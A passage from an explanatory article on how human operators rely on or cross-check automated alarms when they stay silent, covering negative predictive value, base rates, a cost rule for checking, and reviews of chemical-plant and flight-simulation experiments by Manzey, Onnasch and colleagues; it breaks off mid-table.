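# When the alarm stays silent: how operators rely on and check automated systems that report nothing

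## What an alarm's silence says and how an operator can respond

An alarm system classifies the state of a machine, process or place as normal or critical. When it detects a critical state, it gives a signal, such as a tone or a red light. Otherwise it stays silent or shows a green light. Smoke alarms, cockpit warnings, cargo scanners and the software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms all work this way, and all of them make mistakes. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have mostly looked at how people respond to alarms, especially after too many false ones. But people also rely on an alarm's silence. A household smoke alarm is silent almost all the time, and people act on that silence every night when they go to bed without checking for a fire.

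A smoke alarm may be silent because there is no fire, because smoke has not reached the sensor, or because the alarm has no battery. According to a fact sheet from the US National Fire Protection Association, which draws on a 2015 report, battery-powered smoke alarms operated in 80% of fires. Among alarms that were present and failed, 46% had missing or disconnected batteries and 24% had dead ones. Nuisance alarms were the leading reason for disconnection. SDM's *Nearly All US Households Have Smoke Alarms but CO Alarm Awareness Lags* reports a US Consumer Product Safety Commission survey in which about 16% of the households that believed all their alarms worked found at least one problem when they tested them.

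### Four outcomes and two predictive values

An alarm system has four possible outcomes. A hit is an alarm when an event is present, and a miss is silence when one is present. A false alarm is an alarm without an event, and a correct rejection is silence without an event. The base rate is the share of occasions on which an event is present.

Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a doctoral dissertation on how people use fallible detectors, works through a case with 100 occasions and a base rate of 40%:

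| | Event present | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 32 hits | 24 false alarms | 56 |
| Silence | 8 misses | 36 correct rejections | 44 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The columns show that the detector sounded for 32 of the 40 real events, a hit rate of 0.8, and for 24 of the 60 occasions without an event, a false-alarm rate of 0.4. The rows show that 32 of the 56 alarms were right, so the positive predictive value (PPV), the probability that an event is real given an alarm, is 0.57. Of the 44 silences, 36 were right, so the negative predictive value (NPV), the probability that nothing is wrong given silence, is 0.82.

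Operators need the detector's predictive values because they must decide what to do when they can see the alarm or the silence but not the event. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017), an article for managers who buy detection equipment for the US defense and homeland security departments, calls the hit rate and false-alarm rate the developer's view and the predictive values the operator's view. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) says that operators can learn the predictive values more or less accurately from experience, but not the detector's underlying technical properties.

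That is more plausible for the PPV than for the NPV. Operators discover a false alarm as soon as they respond to it, but a miss may go unnoticed, at least until the damage appears. An operator who never checks the system while the alarm is silent therefore gets very little evidence about how often the silence is wrong.

### The same detector where events are rarer

A detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate depend on the detector and its settings, while its predictive values also depend on the base rate. Schuler keeps the detector above (hit rate 0.8, false-alarm rate 0.4) and changes only how often events occur. The table below shows the counts per 100 occasions. The last column, added to Schuler's figures, gives the NPV of a detector that never sounds, which is 1 minus the base rate.

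| Base rate | Misses | Correct rejections | PPV | NPV | NPV of a detector that never sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 54 | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 4 | 48 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 6 | 42 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 8 | 36 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 10 | 30 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

A detector that misses one event in five and sounds on four of every ten occasions when nothing is wrong is a poor one. At a base rate of 10%, its silence is still correct 96% of the time, mainly because events are rare. A device with no sensor, which would always stay silent, would be correct 90% of the time.

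Odds make the detector's own contribution easier to see. At a base rate of 10% the odds of an event are 1 to 9 before the operator knows what the detector has done. After silence they are 2 to 54, or 1 to 27. At a base rate of 40% they fall from 2 to 3 down to 2 to 9. In both cases silence divides the odds by three, and it does so at every base rate, because the detector is silent on 60% of the occasions without an event and on 20% of those with one. That factor of three is all the detector supplies, and the base rate does the rest. (An operator who has noisy evidence of their own, like a radiologist with an image, should after a silence from this detector require evidence three times as strong before declaring an event, by the formula that Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give.)

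So a high NPV can come from rare events rather than a good detector, and nobody can tell which from the NPV alone. Medical testing has the same problem. *Flow Cytometric Analyses of Lymphocyte Markers in Immune Oncology*, a guide to validating laboratory tests on blood cells, says that a test's NPV should exceed 100% minus the prevalence of the disease, which is the NPV of a detector that never sounds. One of its examples of a good result is a blood marker for excluding sepsis, which had an NPV of 100% among 100 patients at a prevalence of 4%. But only four patients had sepsis, and the test cleared only about 27 of the other 96. Clearing 27 of the 100 patients at random would have had about a 28% chance of missing all four sepsis patients and so giving the same NPV.

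The reverse mistake is to take a decent NPV as evidence that the detector misses little. *TRIAGE*, a guide to reporting on clinical AI, describes an NPV of 0.946 as highly reliable in a worked example where the test misses 20% of cases. Both figures are correct. A patient with a negative result can be fairly confident of being well, but one in five patients who are ill gets that same result and is falsely reassured.

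Cazares's own example, an imaginary scanner for air cargo, has a much better detector and much rarer events. Of 10,100 items, 100 contain explosives. The scanner sounds for 90 of these and for 500 harmless items, and staff load the other 9,510 items onto the aircraft without examining them. The NPV is 9,500/9,510, about 0.999, and Cazares concludes that the operator can "rest assured" when the scanner is silent. Some of that assurance is justified, since silence lowers the risk per item from one in 101 to one in 951, but ten items with explosives are still on board. Whether one in 951 is low enough depends on how harmful a miss is and how burdensome a check is, and the NPV accounts for neither.

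An NPV depends on the base rate, so it also describes only the setting in which it was measured. Schuler notes that hazards are typically rare in the real world and that experimenters make them more frequent in the laboratory, because a participant who meets one event in a thousand trials yields little data. Similarly, *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, puts the usual prevalence in medical device studies for regulatory approval at about 50%. In the table above, lowering the prevalence from 50% to 10% raises the same detector's NPV from 0.75 to 0.96. Silence is therefore often wrong at a much higher rate in experiments than at work.

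### What an operator can do about silence

Manzey and colleagues list three ways an operator can respond to an alarm they can verify: follow it, ignore it, or check first. An operator can respond to silence in the same three ways: accept it without checking, which is blind reliance; cross-check it by looking at the underlying data before accepting or rejecting it; or act as if an alarm had sounded, again without checking.

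Cross-checking requires validity information, data that show whether the silence is correct. Schuler's examples are a photograph, a video feed and an in-person visit. Sometimes no such information is available, as with the remote smoke detectors and in-flight icing alerts that Manzey and colleagues mention, and the operator can only go along with the system or act against it. When it is available, checking it usually takes resources, most often time and attention that another task needs.

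The terms for these responses come largely from Joachim Meyer, an industrial engineering researcher. In the experiment reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), students judged visual signals in a task that resembled controlling a production plant, aided by a warning light of varying validity. They adjusted only partly to the validity of the warnings and kept responding to worthless ones until the end of the experiment. Meyer took the results as a sign that trust in a warning system might have two dimensions, compliance and reliance. His later conceptual paper, *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), centers on the distinction between compliance, which is acting as an alarm suggests, and reliance, which is taking no action while the system is silent.

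Meyer analyzed what a rational operator would do and predicted, as stated in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012), that compliance should depend on the PPV and not the NPV, and reliance on the NPV and not the PPV. Each silence is either a miss or a correct rejection, and the NPV is the proportion that are correct rejections. Hits and false alarms happen only when the alarm sounds. If silence is right 99% of the time, frequent false alarms, however annoying, give no reason to doubt it. Experiments disagree about whether real operators keep reliance and compliance this separate.

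The prediction is hard to test because lowering the base rate raises the NPV and lowers the PPV at the same time, as the table shows. An experimenter who varies only the base rate cannot tell which of the two influenced the operator.

The term "reliance" can also obscure whether an operator checked the system. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, favor it because it names behavior that an observer can record without guessing the operator's state of mind. They describe the reliant operator as accepting, often tacitly, that all is well. But a record of actions alone can't distinguish an operator who treats the silence as one piece of evidence, checks the gauges, finds nothing and does nothing from one who relies on the silence alone and never looks. An experiment can separate them only if it also records whether people consulted the validity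 information, so blind reliance needs its own name.

### When checking silence pays

Relying on silence without checking is not always a fault, although it is often called complacency. Checking takes effort every time but helps only when the silence is wrong, so there must be a negative predictive value (NPV) above which it isn't worthwhile. Schuler, drawing on a working paper by dissertation supervisor Jessie Yang, derives the corresponding condition for alarms by comparing expected values. The derivation for silence follows by symmetry.

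Take an operator who faces silence and can check. With probability 1 − NPV there is an event, and the check turns a miss into a hit. With probability NPV there is nothing, and the operator ends with a correct rejection. Either way the operator pays for the check:

Expected value of checking = (1 − NPV) × (value of a hit) + NPV × (value of a correct rejection) − (cost of the check)

An operator who relies blindly gets the same correct rejections and pays for no check, but suffers the misses:

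Expected value of relying = NPV × (value of a correct rejection) − (1 − NPV) × (cost of a miss)

The correct rejections appear in both lines and cancel. Checking is better than blind reliance when

**(1 − NPV) × (value of a hit + cost of a miss) > cost of the check**

The left side is the chance that the silence is wrong, multiplied by the difference in value between catching the event and missing it. Because only that difference matters, an analyst can count a caught event as a gain of 100 or a missed one as a loss of 100, as long as the same 100 is not counted twice.

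Suppose that a miss causes a loss of 100, a hit causes none and a check causes a loss of 2. Checking is then better than relying on a silence when 1 − NPV is more than 2/100, that is, when the NPV is below 0.98. The detector in the first table has an NPV of 0.82, so relying on one of its silences carries an expected loss of about 18, against 2 for checking. With the same detector at a base rate of 10%, the expected loss drops to 3.6, and checking is still better even though 96% of silences are correct. At 5% the NPV is 0.983 and the expected loss is 1.7, so relying on the silence is better. The two options are equal at a base rate of just under 6%.

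For Cazares's cargo scanner, the rule favors checking silent items despite the scanner's high NPV. One silent item in 951 contains explosives, so loading without a check is right only if missing explosives is less than 951 times as bad as examining one more item. A bomb on an aircraft is presumably much worse than that. Too few staff or flights that cannot wait may still justify examining only the 590 items that set off the scanner, but they do so by making each extra check more burdensome, and that burden should be given an explicit figure.

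An operator can usually rule out the third response, acting as if an alarm had sounded. It beats checking only when the expected loss from acting needlessly, NPV × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm), is less than the cost of the check. For example, someone who cannot easily get a second forecast may just take an umbrella when no rain is forecast. But evacuating a building whenever the fire alarm is silent would clearly be worse than checking for a fire.

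The derivation assumes that a check reveals the truth. In the laboratory it usually does, since experimenters can build a window that always displays the correct answer. Elsewhere checks are fallible. If a check finds only a fraction of the events that the system missed (and never raises a false alarm itself), the left side of the inequality must be multiplied by that fraction. In the worked example, a check that finds half of the missed events is worth making only when the NPV is below 0.96. The operator at the 10% base rate, who had good reason to check when the check was perfect, now has slightly too little. An operator who checks a silent system by looking at a display fed by the same broken sensor learns nothing, so the rule doesn't justify that check, and the sensible response is to find a better one.

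The rule also assumes that the operator knows the NPV. But someone who correctly decides to stop checking also stops finding misses. If the alarm's battery then dies, the NPV falls and the operator sees no sign of it. An occasional check may catch an event, but it also tests the system, and the inequality leaves out the value of that test.

Apart from such tests, the rule implies that a rational operator would either always check or never check, because its terms are the same at every silence as long as the NPV, the stakes and the effort of checking stay the same. The operator would switch only when something changed, for instance when a second task made checking harder. Manzey and colleagues describe the same all-or-nothing logic for alarms. Researchers call this an extreme strategy, and in practice they apply the term to anyone who gives the same response at least 90% of the time.

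People often do something in between, such as probability matching, in which an operator follows the system about as often as it is right, for example 80% of the time when it is right 80% of the time. This feels proportionate, but with the detector in the first table and the costs above, an operator who accepts 82% of the silences and checks the other 18% loses about 15 per silence on average, while one who always checks loses 2. The operator doesn't know which silences are wrong, so checking 18% of them catches only 18% of the misses.

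Evidence that people respond this way comes mostly from studies of alarms. Manzey and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues in which alarms were right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most participants responded to roughly the same percentage of alarms as were right. Only about 10% responded to all of the alarms when 75% were right, or to none when 25% were right.

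## Chemical plant experiments: relying on silence or checking it

Bliss studied how participants responded to alarms, and most experimenters of the time recorded little else. Manzey and colleagues also recorded what participants did when the alarm was silent. They ran four laboratory experiments with a total of 256 participants. The experiments differed mainly in whether participants could check the system and how burdensome checking was.

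### The simulated control room

Each participant ran part of an imaginary chemical plant on a computer and had two tasks. In the first, the screen showed how much of a chemical the plant had and how much it needed, and the participant had 15 seconds to type the difference and click to order it. The second task was quality control. Containers of the finished product arrived one by one, 100 in a block of about 13 minutes, and an automatic system judged each of them. A green light meant that the molecular weight was acceptable, and a red light meant that it was too high. The container passed unless the participant clicked a "rework" button within five seconds. The green light corresponds to a smoke alarm staying silent, although it is easier to notice.

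A correct order earned 1.5 points. A correct decision about a container earned 2 points, and passing a defective container or reworking a good one lost 2. Points were converted into money, and in experiment 1 participants received €7 and could earn up to €8 more. Wiczorek and Manzey (2010) explain in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* that they based these payoffs on the time structure of the two tasks so that participants would treat both as equally important.

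The detector had a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4, the same as the detector in Schuler's example. Manzey and colleagues kept these rates fixed and varied the share of defective containers (the base rate) across five conditions. The last three columns of the table follow from these two rates and the base rate.

| Base rate of defects | NPV | PPV | Red lights per 100 containers | Green lights per 100 containers | Defects among the green lights |
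|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.98 | 0.10 | 42 | 58 | 1 |
| 18% | 0.93 | 0.30 | 47 | 53 | 4 |
| 33% | 0.86 | 0.50 | 53 | 47 | 7 |
| 54% | 0.72 | 0.70 | 62 | 38 | 11 |
| 81% | 0.41 | 0.90 | 72 | 28 | 16 |

Each participant worked in only one condition, so every comparison is between groups of 10 to 16 people. They first practiced on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each wrong decision, and then estimated how often the system had been right and wrong. Their estimates were usually close, and the researchers then showed them the true counts. Participants therefore knew the NPV before the experiment began, which operators outside a laboratory rarely do.

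### No way to check

In experiment 1 the 56 participants had no validity information, so they could judge a green light only by the odds that it was correct. In the groups with an NPV of 0.98, 0.93 and 0.86, every participant let at least 90% of the green-lit containers pass in the second block. At 0.72 and 0.41 some participants sent a share of them for rework, and two of the ten people in the 0.41 group sent at least 90%. Only the 0.41 group differed reliably from the others, and its distrust grew from the first block to the second.

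Participants lost 2 points for either kind of error, so without a check, relying on a green light was the better choice whenever the NPV was above 0.5. Complete reliance was as correct at 0.86 as at 0.98, so the results from the first three groups don't show that people fail to notice a fall in NPV between those levels. At 0.41, letting a green-lit container pass lost 0.36 points on average, while reworking it blindly gained 0.36. Manzey and colleagues describe the two participants who reworked nearly everything as having completely lost their reliance on the system, but those two had also found the strategy that earned the most points. Most of the group relied on silence more than they should have.

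### An eight-second check

Experiment 2 had 80 new participants, 16 in each condition, who could check the containers themselves. To check a container, they clicked a "check" button, picked the container from a list, waited two seconds for an image of the heat inside it and then chose "rework" or "continue". The image was always accurate. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on their orders.

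Almost no participants now intervened after a green light without checking first, even at an NPV of 0.41. They either accepted the green light or checked it, and checking rose in steps as the NPV fell. Participants checked almost no green lights at an NPV of 0.98 and about 40% at 0.93. The 0.86 group relied on green lights about as much as the 0.93 group. The 0.72 and 0.41 groups relied on them less, though the difference between 0.93 and 0.72 fell just short of statistical significance.

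A five-point fall in the NPV had no visible effect when people could not check but made a large difference when they could, which Manzey and colleagues call remarkable. Some of this difference is rational. Being able to check raises the NPV at which blind reliance stops being the best choice, because the alternative is no longer a blind rework that spoils good containers. How much of the difference this explains depends on how far that NPV rises.

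### What the check was worth

For the checking rule, catching a defect is worth 4 points more than missing it, because a catch gains 2 points and a miss loses 2. Each check takes eight seconds that could be spent on ordering. Manzey and colleagues did not convert those seconds into points, so the figures below are estimates.

Experiment 1 gives one estimate of how many points are lost by taking time to check, because nobody there spent time on checks. In the three groups with the highest NPVs, participants sent an average of 74.67 correct orders per block. That is 112 points in 780 seconds, or 0.14 points per second, so eight seconds of work is worth about 1.15 points. By this estimate, checking gains more points than it loses when (1 − NPV) × 4 is more than 1.15, which is at any NPV below about 0.71.

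This estimate of the points lost per check is probably too high. In experiment 2, the groups with the same three NPVs sent 60.51 orders per block, 14 fewer, and so lost 21 points. They checked almost all red lights and a fair share of green ones, which I roughly estimate from the reported pattern at perhaps 50 containers per block. Fifty checks of eight seconds would fill half the block, but orders fell by only a fifth. Participants may have had time to spare in experiment 1, or they may have worked faster in experiment 2, where the maximum bonus was €15. A loss of 21 points over 50 checks is about 0.42 points per check, which gives a break-even NPV of about 0.89.

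| NPV | Average gain from checking a green light | Better choice if a check costs 1.15 points | Better choice if a check costs 0.42 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.08 | Rely | Rely |
| 0.93 | 0.28 | Rely | Rely |
| 0.86 | 0.56 | Rely | Check |
| 0.72 | 1.12 | About even | Check |
| 0.41 | 2.36 | Check | Check |

The two estimates of the points lost by checking lead to different conclusions for the middle of the table but the same conclusions for 0.98 and 0.93. At 0.98, participants were right not to check. At 0.93, they checked about 40% of green lights when, by either estimate, they should have checked none. Checking would have been worthwhile there only if each check lost them less than 0.28 points, equivalent to just under two seconds of ordering at the pace of experiment 1, and the image alone took two seconds to appear.

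A participant in the 0.93 group who made the mistake of checking 40% of about 53 green lights lost between 3 and 18 points in a block that could earn nearly 300, so nobody would have felt strong pressure to stop.

At 0.41 the error ran the other way. Checking every green light was the best choice at both prices, and because a check always revealed the truth, a group that checked everything would have made no mistakes on green lights. The share of correct decisions on green lights instead fell steadily as the NPV fell, so people were still letting some defects through unexamined. Their checking rose gradually across a range in which the rule calls for a jump from never to always. (At least the averages did. A mean of 40% could come from 16 people who each checked two green lights in five, or from six who checked nearly all and ten who checked hardly any, and for green lights the published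 results of experiment 2 give only group figures.)

Participants checked red lights even more often. Manzey and colleagues had expected them to check alarms mostly when the PPV was near 0.5 and to ignore them when it was 0.1. But participants in the 0.1 group checked almost all of their red lights, although nine in ten were false, and none ignored 90% of them. The researchers call this over-checking. It improved decisions, with 98% correct on red lights at a PPV of 0.1 against 82% at 0.7, but it took time away from the orders. By the estimate above, checking these alarms gained 0.4 points each, which was clearly less than the points lost to checking at the higher rate and roughly equal to them at the lower rate.

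### Longer checks and a busier operator

In experiment 3, 60 participants had to inspect both temperature and pressure, which lengthened the check to about 14 seconds. They checked less than in experiment 2, and the drop was larger for green lights than for red. The difference between experiments accounted for 8.5% of the otherwise unexplained variation in checks of green lights and 3.4% in checks of red lights. The order of the five conditions stayed the same, and participants still checked more red lights than they followed or ignored at every PPV up to 0.7.

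At the rate from experiment 1, the 14 seconds a check took were worth 2 points, the most that any check could gain in this game, since the gain peaks when a light is right half the time. On that estimate, nobody in experiment 3 should have checked anything. On the lower estimate, scaled up to 0.74 points, checking a green light would still have been worthwhile below an NPV of about 0.82. Two of the 12 people in the 0.41 group sent more than 90% of green-lit containers for rework without looking. On the higher estimate they were right again, because blind rework lost an average of 1.64 points per light, compared with about 2 for a check and 2.36 for blind reliance.

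In experiment 4, another 60 participants had a third task, exchanging coolant between tanks by opening and closing valves in the correct order, for 7.5 points per completed exchange. The third task had a much more visible effect on how they treated silence. When the NPV fell from 0.98 to 0.93, checks of green lights rose only to about 9%, against about 40% in experiment 2. Even at an NPV of 0.72, participants checked only about 30% of green lights, although more than a quarter of green lights were then wrong. Almost nobody acted on a green light without looking. Participants also began to ignore red lights again at a PPV of 0.1, where three of the 12 ignored more than 90% of them.

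Manzey and colleagues suggest that the heavier workload led to more rational choices where predictive values were extreme. The estimate supports this for silence with an NPV of 0.93, where participants should have checked very little, but the case is less clear at 0.72. Participants in experiment 4 earned about 163 points per block on their other two tasks, compared with 92 points from ordering alone in experiment 2. If a check still took eight seconds, participants lost up to 1.7 points by making it, and relying on green lights was the better choice down to an NPV of about 0.58. But coolant keeps flowing while the operator looks elsewhere, so the actual loss was smaller, perhaps small enough to make some of the skipped checks worthwhile.

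Lengthening the check from eight to 14 seconds was a 75% increase, and adding the coolant task raised the value of a second of work by at most about the same proportion. Yet participants with the longer check cut back a little at every level, while those with the extra task almost stopped checking at 0.93. Participants may check when they have a moment to spare, rather than weighing the points they would lose, and in experiment 4 they seldom had time. The separate groups of 12 were too small to support a firmer conclusion.

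### Five points of NPV against twenty points of PPV

Gérard and Manzey had already found that reliance is fragile (*Are false alarms not as bad as supposed after all?*, 2010). Reliance fell by about 25% when the NPV dropped from 0.98 to 0.93, while the PPV had to drop from 0.9 to 0.7 before compliance fell by a similar amount. Wiczorek and colleagues cite the result as a sign that a few misses do disproportionate harm.

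The 2010 result is probably not independent evidence. The 2014 design includes all four of its predictive values, and Gérard is an author of both publications. The laboratory also published parts of its data early. Wiczorek and Manzey's 56 participants (27 women and 29 men, mean age 26.98) are those of experiment 1. But the 2010 result can't come from experiment 1, where people left green lights alone at both 0.98 and 0.93 and followed nearly all red lights at both 0.7 and 0.9. It looks like a version of experiment 2, though a 25% fall doesn't match the rise in checking from zero to about 40%, and the 2014 article doesn't list the chapter among its references. The overlap isn't certain, but it is safer to count the two as one finding.

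Comparing a 20-percentage-point drop in PPV with a 5-point drop in NPV also exaggerates the contrast. When NPV falls from 0.98 to 0.93, silence is wrong 7% of the time instead of 2%, and when PPV falls from 0.9 to 0.7, an alarm is wrong 30% of the time instead of 10%. Errors become about three times as common in both cases, so someone who roughly tracks how often the system is wrong might well react about equally. But the average loss from going along with the system rises by only 0.2 payoff points per green light, compared with 0.8 per red light. People who reacted equally to both changes were therefore much more sensitive to silence than the payoffs justified.

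### Why misses might weigh more

A red alarm light with a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.9 leaves the operator as uncertain as one with a PPV of 0.1. Following every alarm at 0.9 is wrong 10% of the time, as is ignoring every alarm at 0.1, and both mistakes carried the same penalty. Participants in experiment 2 mostly accepted a 10% risk of needless rework but checked when the risk was a missed defect.

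Manzey and colleagues point out that the story of a chemical plant may have made a miss seem worse than the 2 points it lost participants. By a rough calculation, checking green lights at an NPV of 0.93 would be worthwhile only if participants valued the difference between catching a defect and missing it at about 16 points when a check lost them more points, or 6 when it lost them fewer. The actual difference in the game was 4. The higher values are plausible for someone imagining a real plant, but they would not explain why the same people left some green lights unchecked at an NPV of 0.41.

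Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, compared two cover stories with the same payoffs. Their 72 students saw a blurred image of nine digits for one second and had to decide whether it contained a 3, helped by a system that signaled "target" or "no target". They won or lost 10 points per decision and could give up 2 points for another look of three seconds. Half were told that they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and half that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. The cancer story increased second looks overall, and more so after "no target" than after "target". When the system's PPV and NPV were both 0.8, students took more second looks after "no target" than after "target" under both stories.

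Wiczorek and Meyer attribute this to an aversion to omission errors, meaning failures to act when action was needed. They concede that even with the tissue story, participants may have felt they were searching for something, because only one kind of image contained the digit. A simpler explanation, without assuming any aversion, is that someone who has spotted a 3 has little reason to look again, while someone who hasn't can't tell whether it is absent or was too blurred to see in a second. This explanation doesn't apply to the chemical plant, where participants saw nothing of a container until they checked it.

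Another possible explanation is a preference for following the machine. In *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, Günzler and Manzey describe people who accept a little uncertainty when they comply with an alarm but not when they contradict it, and ask whether perceived risk or a general bias toward action is responsible. Manzey and colleagues suggest that an error made by following an aid may feel more excusable than one made by ignoring it. This fits the red lights but not the green ones, because accepting a green light also means following the aid, and at 0.93 participants were unwilling to accept 40% of the green lights. A bias toward action would explain the responses to both colors, and so would a dislike of misses. The plant experiments can't separate these two explanations because every miss in them came from inaction.

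People may also check because they think it is their job. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) describes an experiment in which participants relied too little on an aid that was better at the task than they were. The researchers suspect that people treat an aid as a teammate and feel they should do their share. A participant in the plant with little to do between orders could easily feel the same. Outside the laboratory, testing the system would be a good reason to check, but it cannot explain the extra checks here because the plant participants already knew the true counts and the detector never deteriorated.

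### What changed along with the NPV

Manzey and colleagues lowered the NPV only by making defects more common. In the group with an NPV of 0.98, 5% of containers were defective, and a participant who checked all 42 red lights in a block would find 4 defects. In the 0.93 group, 18% were defective, and checking all 47 red lights would turn up 14. The second participant has reason to think the plant produces a lot of bad containers, and might check green lights for that reason without considering how often a green light is wrong. A rational operator would behave the same way whether reasoning from the base rate or from the NPV, because the NPV depends on the base rate. But we can't tell from the results whether people respond to the NPV itself, so they are a poor basis for predicting what would happen if engineers raised the NPV by building a detector that missed fewer defects.

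The PPV rose whenever the NPV fell, so the group whose alarms were most often false also had the most reliable green lights. That group trusted green lights most, although some other experiments suggest that many false alarms also make people doubt silence. Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms weakened reliance, but they admit that their design was not built to detect this. The larger effect of the NPV could have hidden such an effect, in which case the experiments understate how strongly the NPV affects reliance.

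The groups also saw different numbers of green lights. Each participant saw 58 per block in the 0.98 group and 28 in the 0.41 group, so checking every green light took the second group about half as much work. Checking them all may have seemed more manageable when there were fewer.

No experimenter can avoid this problem completely, because the quantities are tied together:

**base rate = (share of alarms × PPV) + (share of silences × (1 − NPV))**

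If the NPV changes and the PPV stays fixed, the base rate or the share of alarms must also change. Wiczorek and colleagues compared NPVs of 0.75 and 0.95 while holding the PPV at 0.9 and the base rate at 50%. These values imply that the share of occasions with an alarm rose from about 38% to 53%. An experimenter can choose which quantity changes with the NPV, and can let a different one change with it in a second experiment.

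## Engine-gauge monitoring: where operators look while the alarm is silent

In the chemical-plant study, Manzey and colleagues lowered the NPV by making defects more common. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, changed the detector instead. Every participant faced the same number of failures, and the groups differed only in how many of them the alarm missed. The researchers also tracked participants' eyes, so they could tell whether someone looked at the underlying data while the alarm was silent, even if that person then took no action.

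### Three tasks and an alarm that misses failures

The 65 participants, students at a faculty of mechanical engineering and transport, did three tasks at once in a flight simulation. They kept a drifting cursor on a target with a joystick, pumped fuel from supply tanks into two main tanks, and watched four engine gauges. Each gauge's pointer normally wobbled around the middle of its scale. When an engine failed, the pointer jumped two units up or down and wobbled there until the participant pressed the right key. If the participant didn't do so within ten seconds, the pointer went back by itself, and the participant got no signal that they had missed a failure.

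Sixteen engine failures occurred in each of three ten-minute blocks. One group of 13 participants had no alarm, and four other groups of 13 had a red alert above the gauges. The alert showed that an engine had failed but not which one. Depending on the group, it caught 11, 12, 14 or 15 of the 16 failures in a block (68.75%, 75%, 87.5% or 93.75%). The two lowest rates fall on either side of 70%, below which an earlier pooled analysis had found that such aids stop helping. The alert never came on without a failure, so its PPV was 1 in every group. The researchers told participants that the alarm was imperfect, but not how imperfect, and that all three tasks mattered equally.

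### Silence without separate occasions

These percentages are hit rates, though Onnasch and colleagues call them the alarm's reliability. Converting them into NPVs requires an arbitrary choice about how to count silences. In the chemical plant, each green light belonged to one container, so it counted as one silence. Here the alert stays off between failures, and 40 seconds without an alert could count as one silence, or four, or 40.

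The length of the period makes a large difference to the NPV. If an analyst divides each block into 60 ten-second periods and puts each failure in its own period, 44 periods have no failure. The weakest alarm is then silent in 49 periods and misses a failure in five of them, so its NPV is 0.90. The best alarm is silent in 45 and misses a failure in one, so its NPV is 0.98. If the analyst instead uses one-second periods and assigns each failure to the second in which it begins, the NPVs are 0.992 and 0.998. Neither pair should therefore be compared with the chemical plant's 0.93 or 0.98, although the better alarm has the higher NPV whichever period the analyst picks.

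Counting missed failures per hour avoids the problem. The weakest alarm missed 30 per hour and the best missed six, and each failure stayed visible for up to ten seconds. A participant who glanced at the gauges at a random moment of silence would therefore find a missed failure at most about one time in ten with the weakest alarm and one time in fifty with the best. The checking rule can use this probability in place of 1 − NPV, with the glance as the check.

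### Where participants looked

Participants with the two best alarms spent a small, constant share of their looking time on the gauges through all three blocks. The 75% group spent a somewhat larger share, which also stayed steady. The share rose considerably from block to block in the 68.75% group, which had the weakest alarm, and in the group with no alarm. Onnasch and colleagues conclude that the 68.75% group watched the gauges as if they had no alarm. An earlier eye-tracking study of simulated unmanned flight found a similar shift of gaze toward a task whose alarm missed many events.

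When the researchers separated the time when the alert was on from the time when it was off, they found that looking increased only in silence. While the alert was on, all groups looked at the gauges a little less as they gained practice, and the alarm's hit rate made no visible difference. Meyer's analysis predicts this pattern, because every alarm was true in every group, but silence was more reliable in some groups than in others. The time spent on the joystick task during alarms fits the analysis less well. It kept increasing in the two groups with the best alerts and fell slightly in the other two, so the number of misses had some influence on behavior during alarms too.

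Participants could learn how reliable their alarm was only by noticing a displaced pointer while the alert was off. After the second block, the groups' average estimates of its reliability were 67%, 72%, 80% and 87%, which ranked the alarms correctly. The two groups with the best alarms significantly underestimated them. So those participants did not neglect the gauges out of a belief that the alarm was perfect, and they may have heeded the researchers' warning.

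The extra looking in the 68.75% group hurt their performance on the joystick task. Their average tracking error rose from 117.6 in the first block to 126.9 in the third (about 8%), while every other group reduced its error by between 5% and 12%. But the 68.75% group had the lowest error at the start, and by the third block all five groups were between 124.6 and 129.6. Participants had not had time to learn the alarm's quality when the first block began, so the early lead may just reflect which 13 people were in the group. The decline is more convincing because eye-tracking shows that gaze moved from the tracking task to the gauges over the same period. The groups did not differ on the fuel task.

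People seem not to adjust their monitoring to reliability when they watch several automated displays together. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, gave each of 96 participants three displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Participants spread their gaze roughly equally over the three and detected errors about equally well on each. They failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. The gaze of Onnasch's groups may have followed the alarm's quality because each group had only one alarm to learn about.

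### Catching a smaller share of fewer misses

Joint detection is the percentage of failures that the participant or the alarm caught. Participants without an alarm caught 73% of failures. Joint detection was above 90% in all four alarm groups and rose with the hit rate, though the groups did not differ significantly.

Onnasch and colleagues report only the joint percentages, but the share of the alarm's misses that people caught follows from them if every alarm counts as a detected failure. With the weakest alarm, for instance, joint detection exceeded the alarm's own 68.75% by 21.95 points out of a possible 31.25, or 70%. (If participants sometimes failed to answer an alarm, they must have caught more of the misses than the table shows.)

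| Alarm's hit rate | Misses per block | Share of misses that participants caught | Joint detection | Failures nobody caught, per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | – | – | 73.2% | 4.3 |
| 68.75% | 5 | 70% | 90.7% | 1.5 |
| 75% | 4 | 70% | 92.5% | 1.2 |
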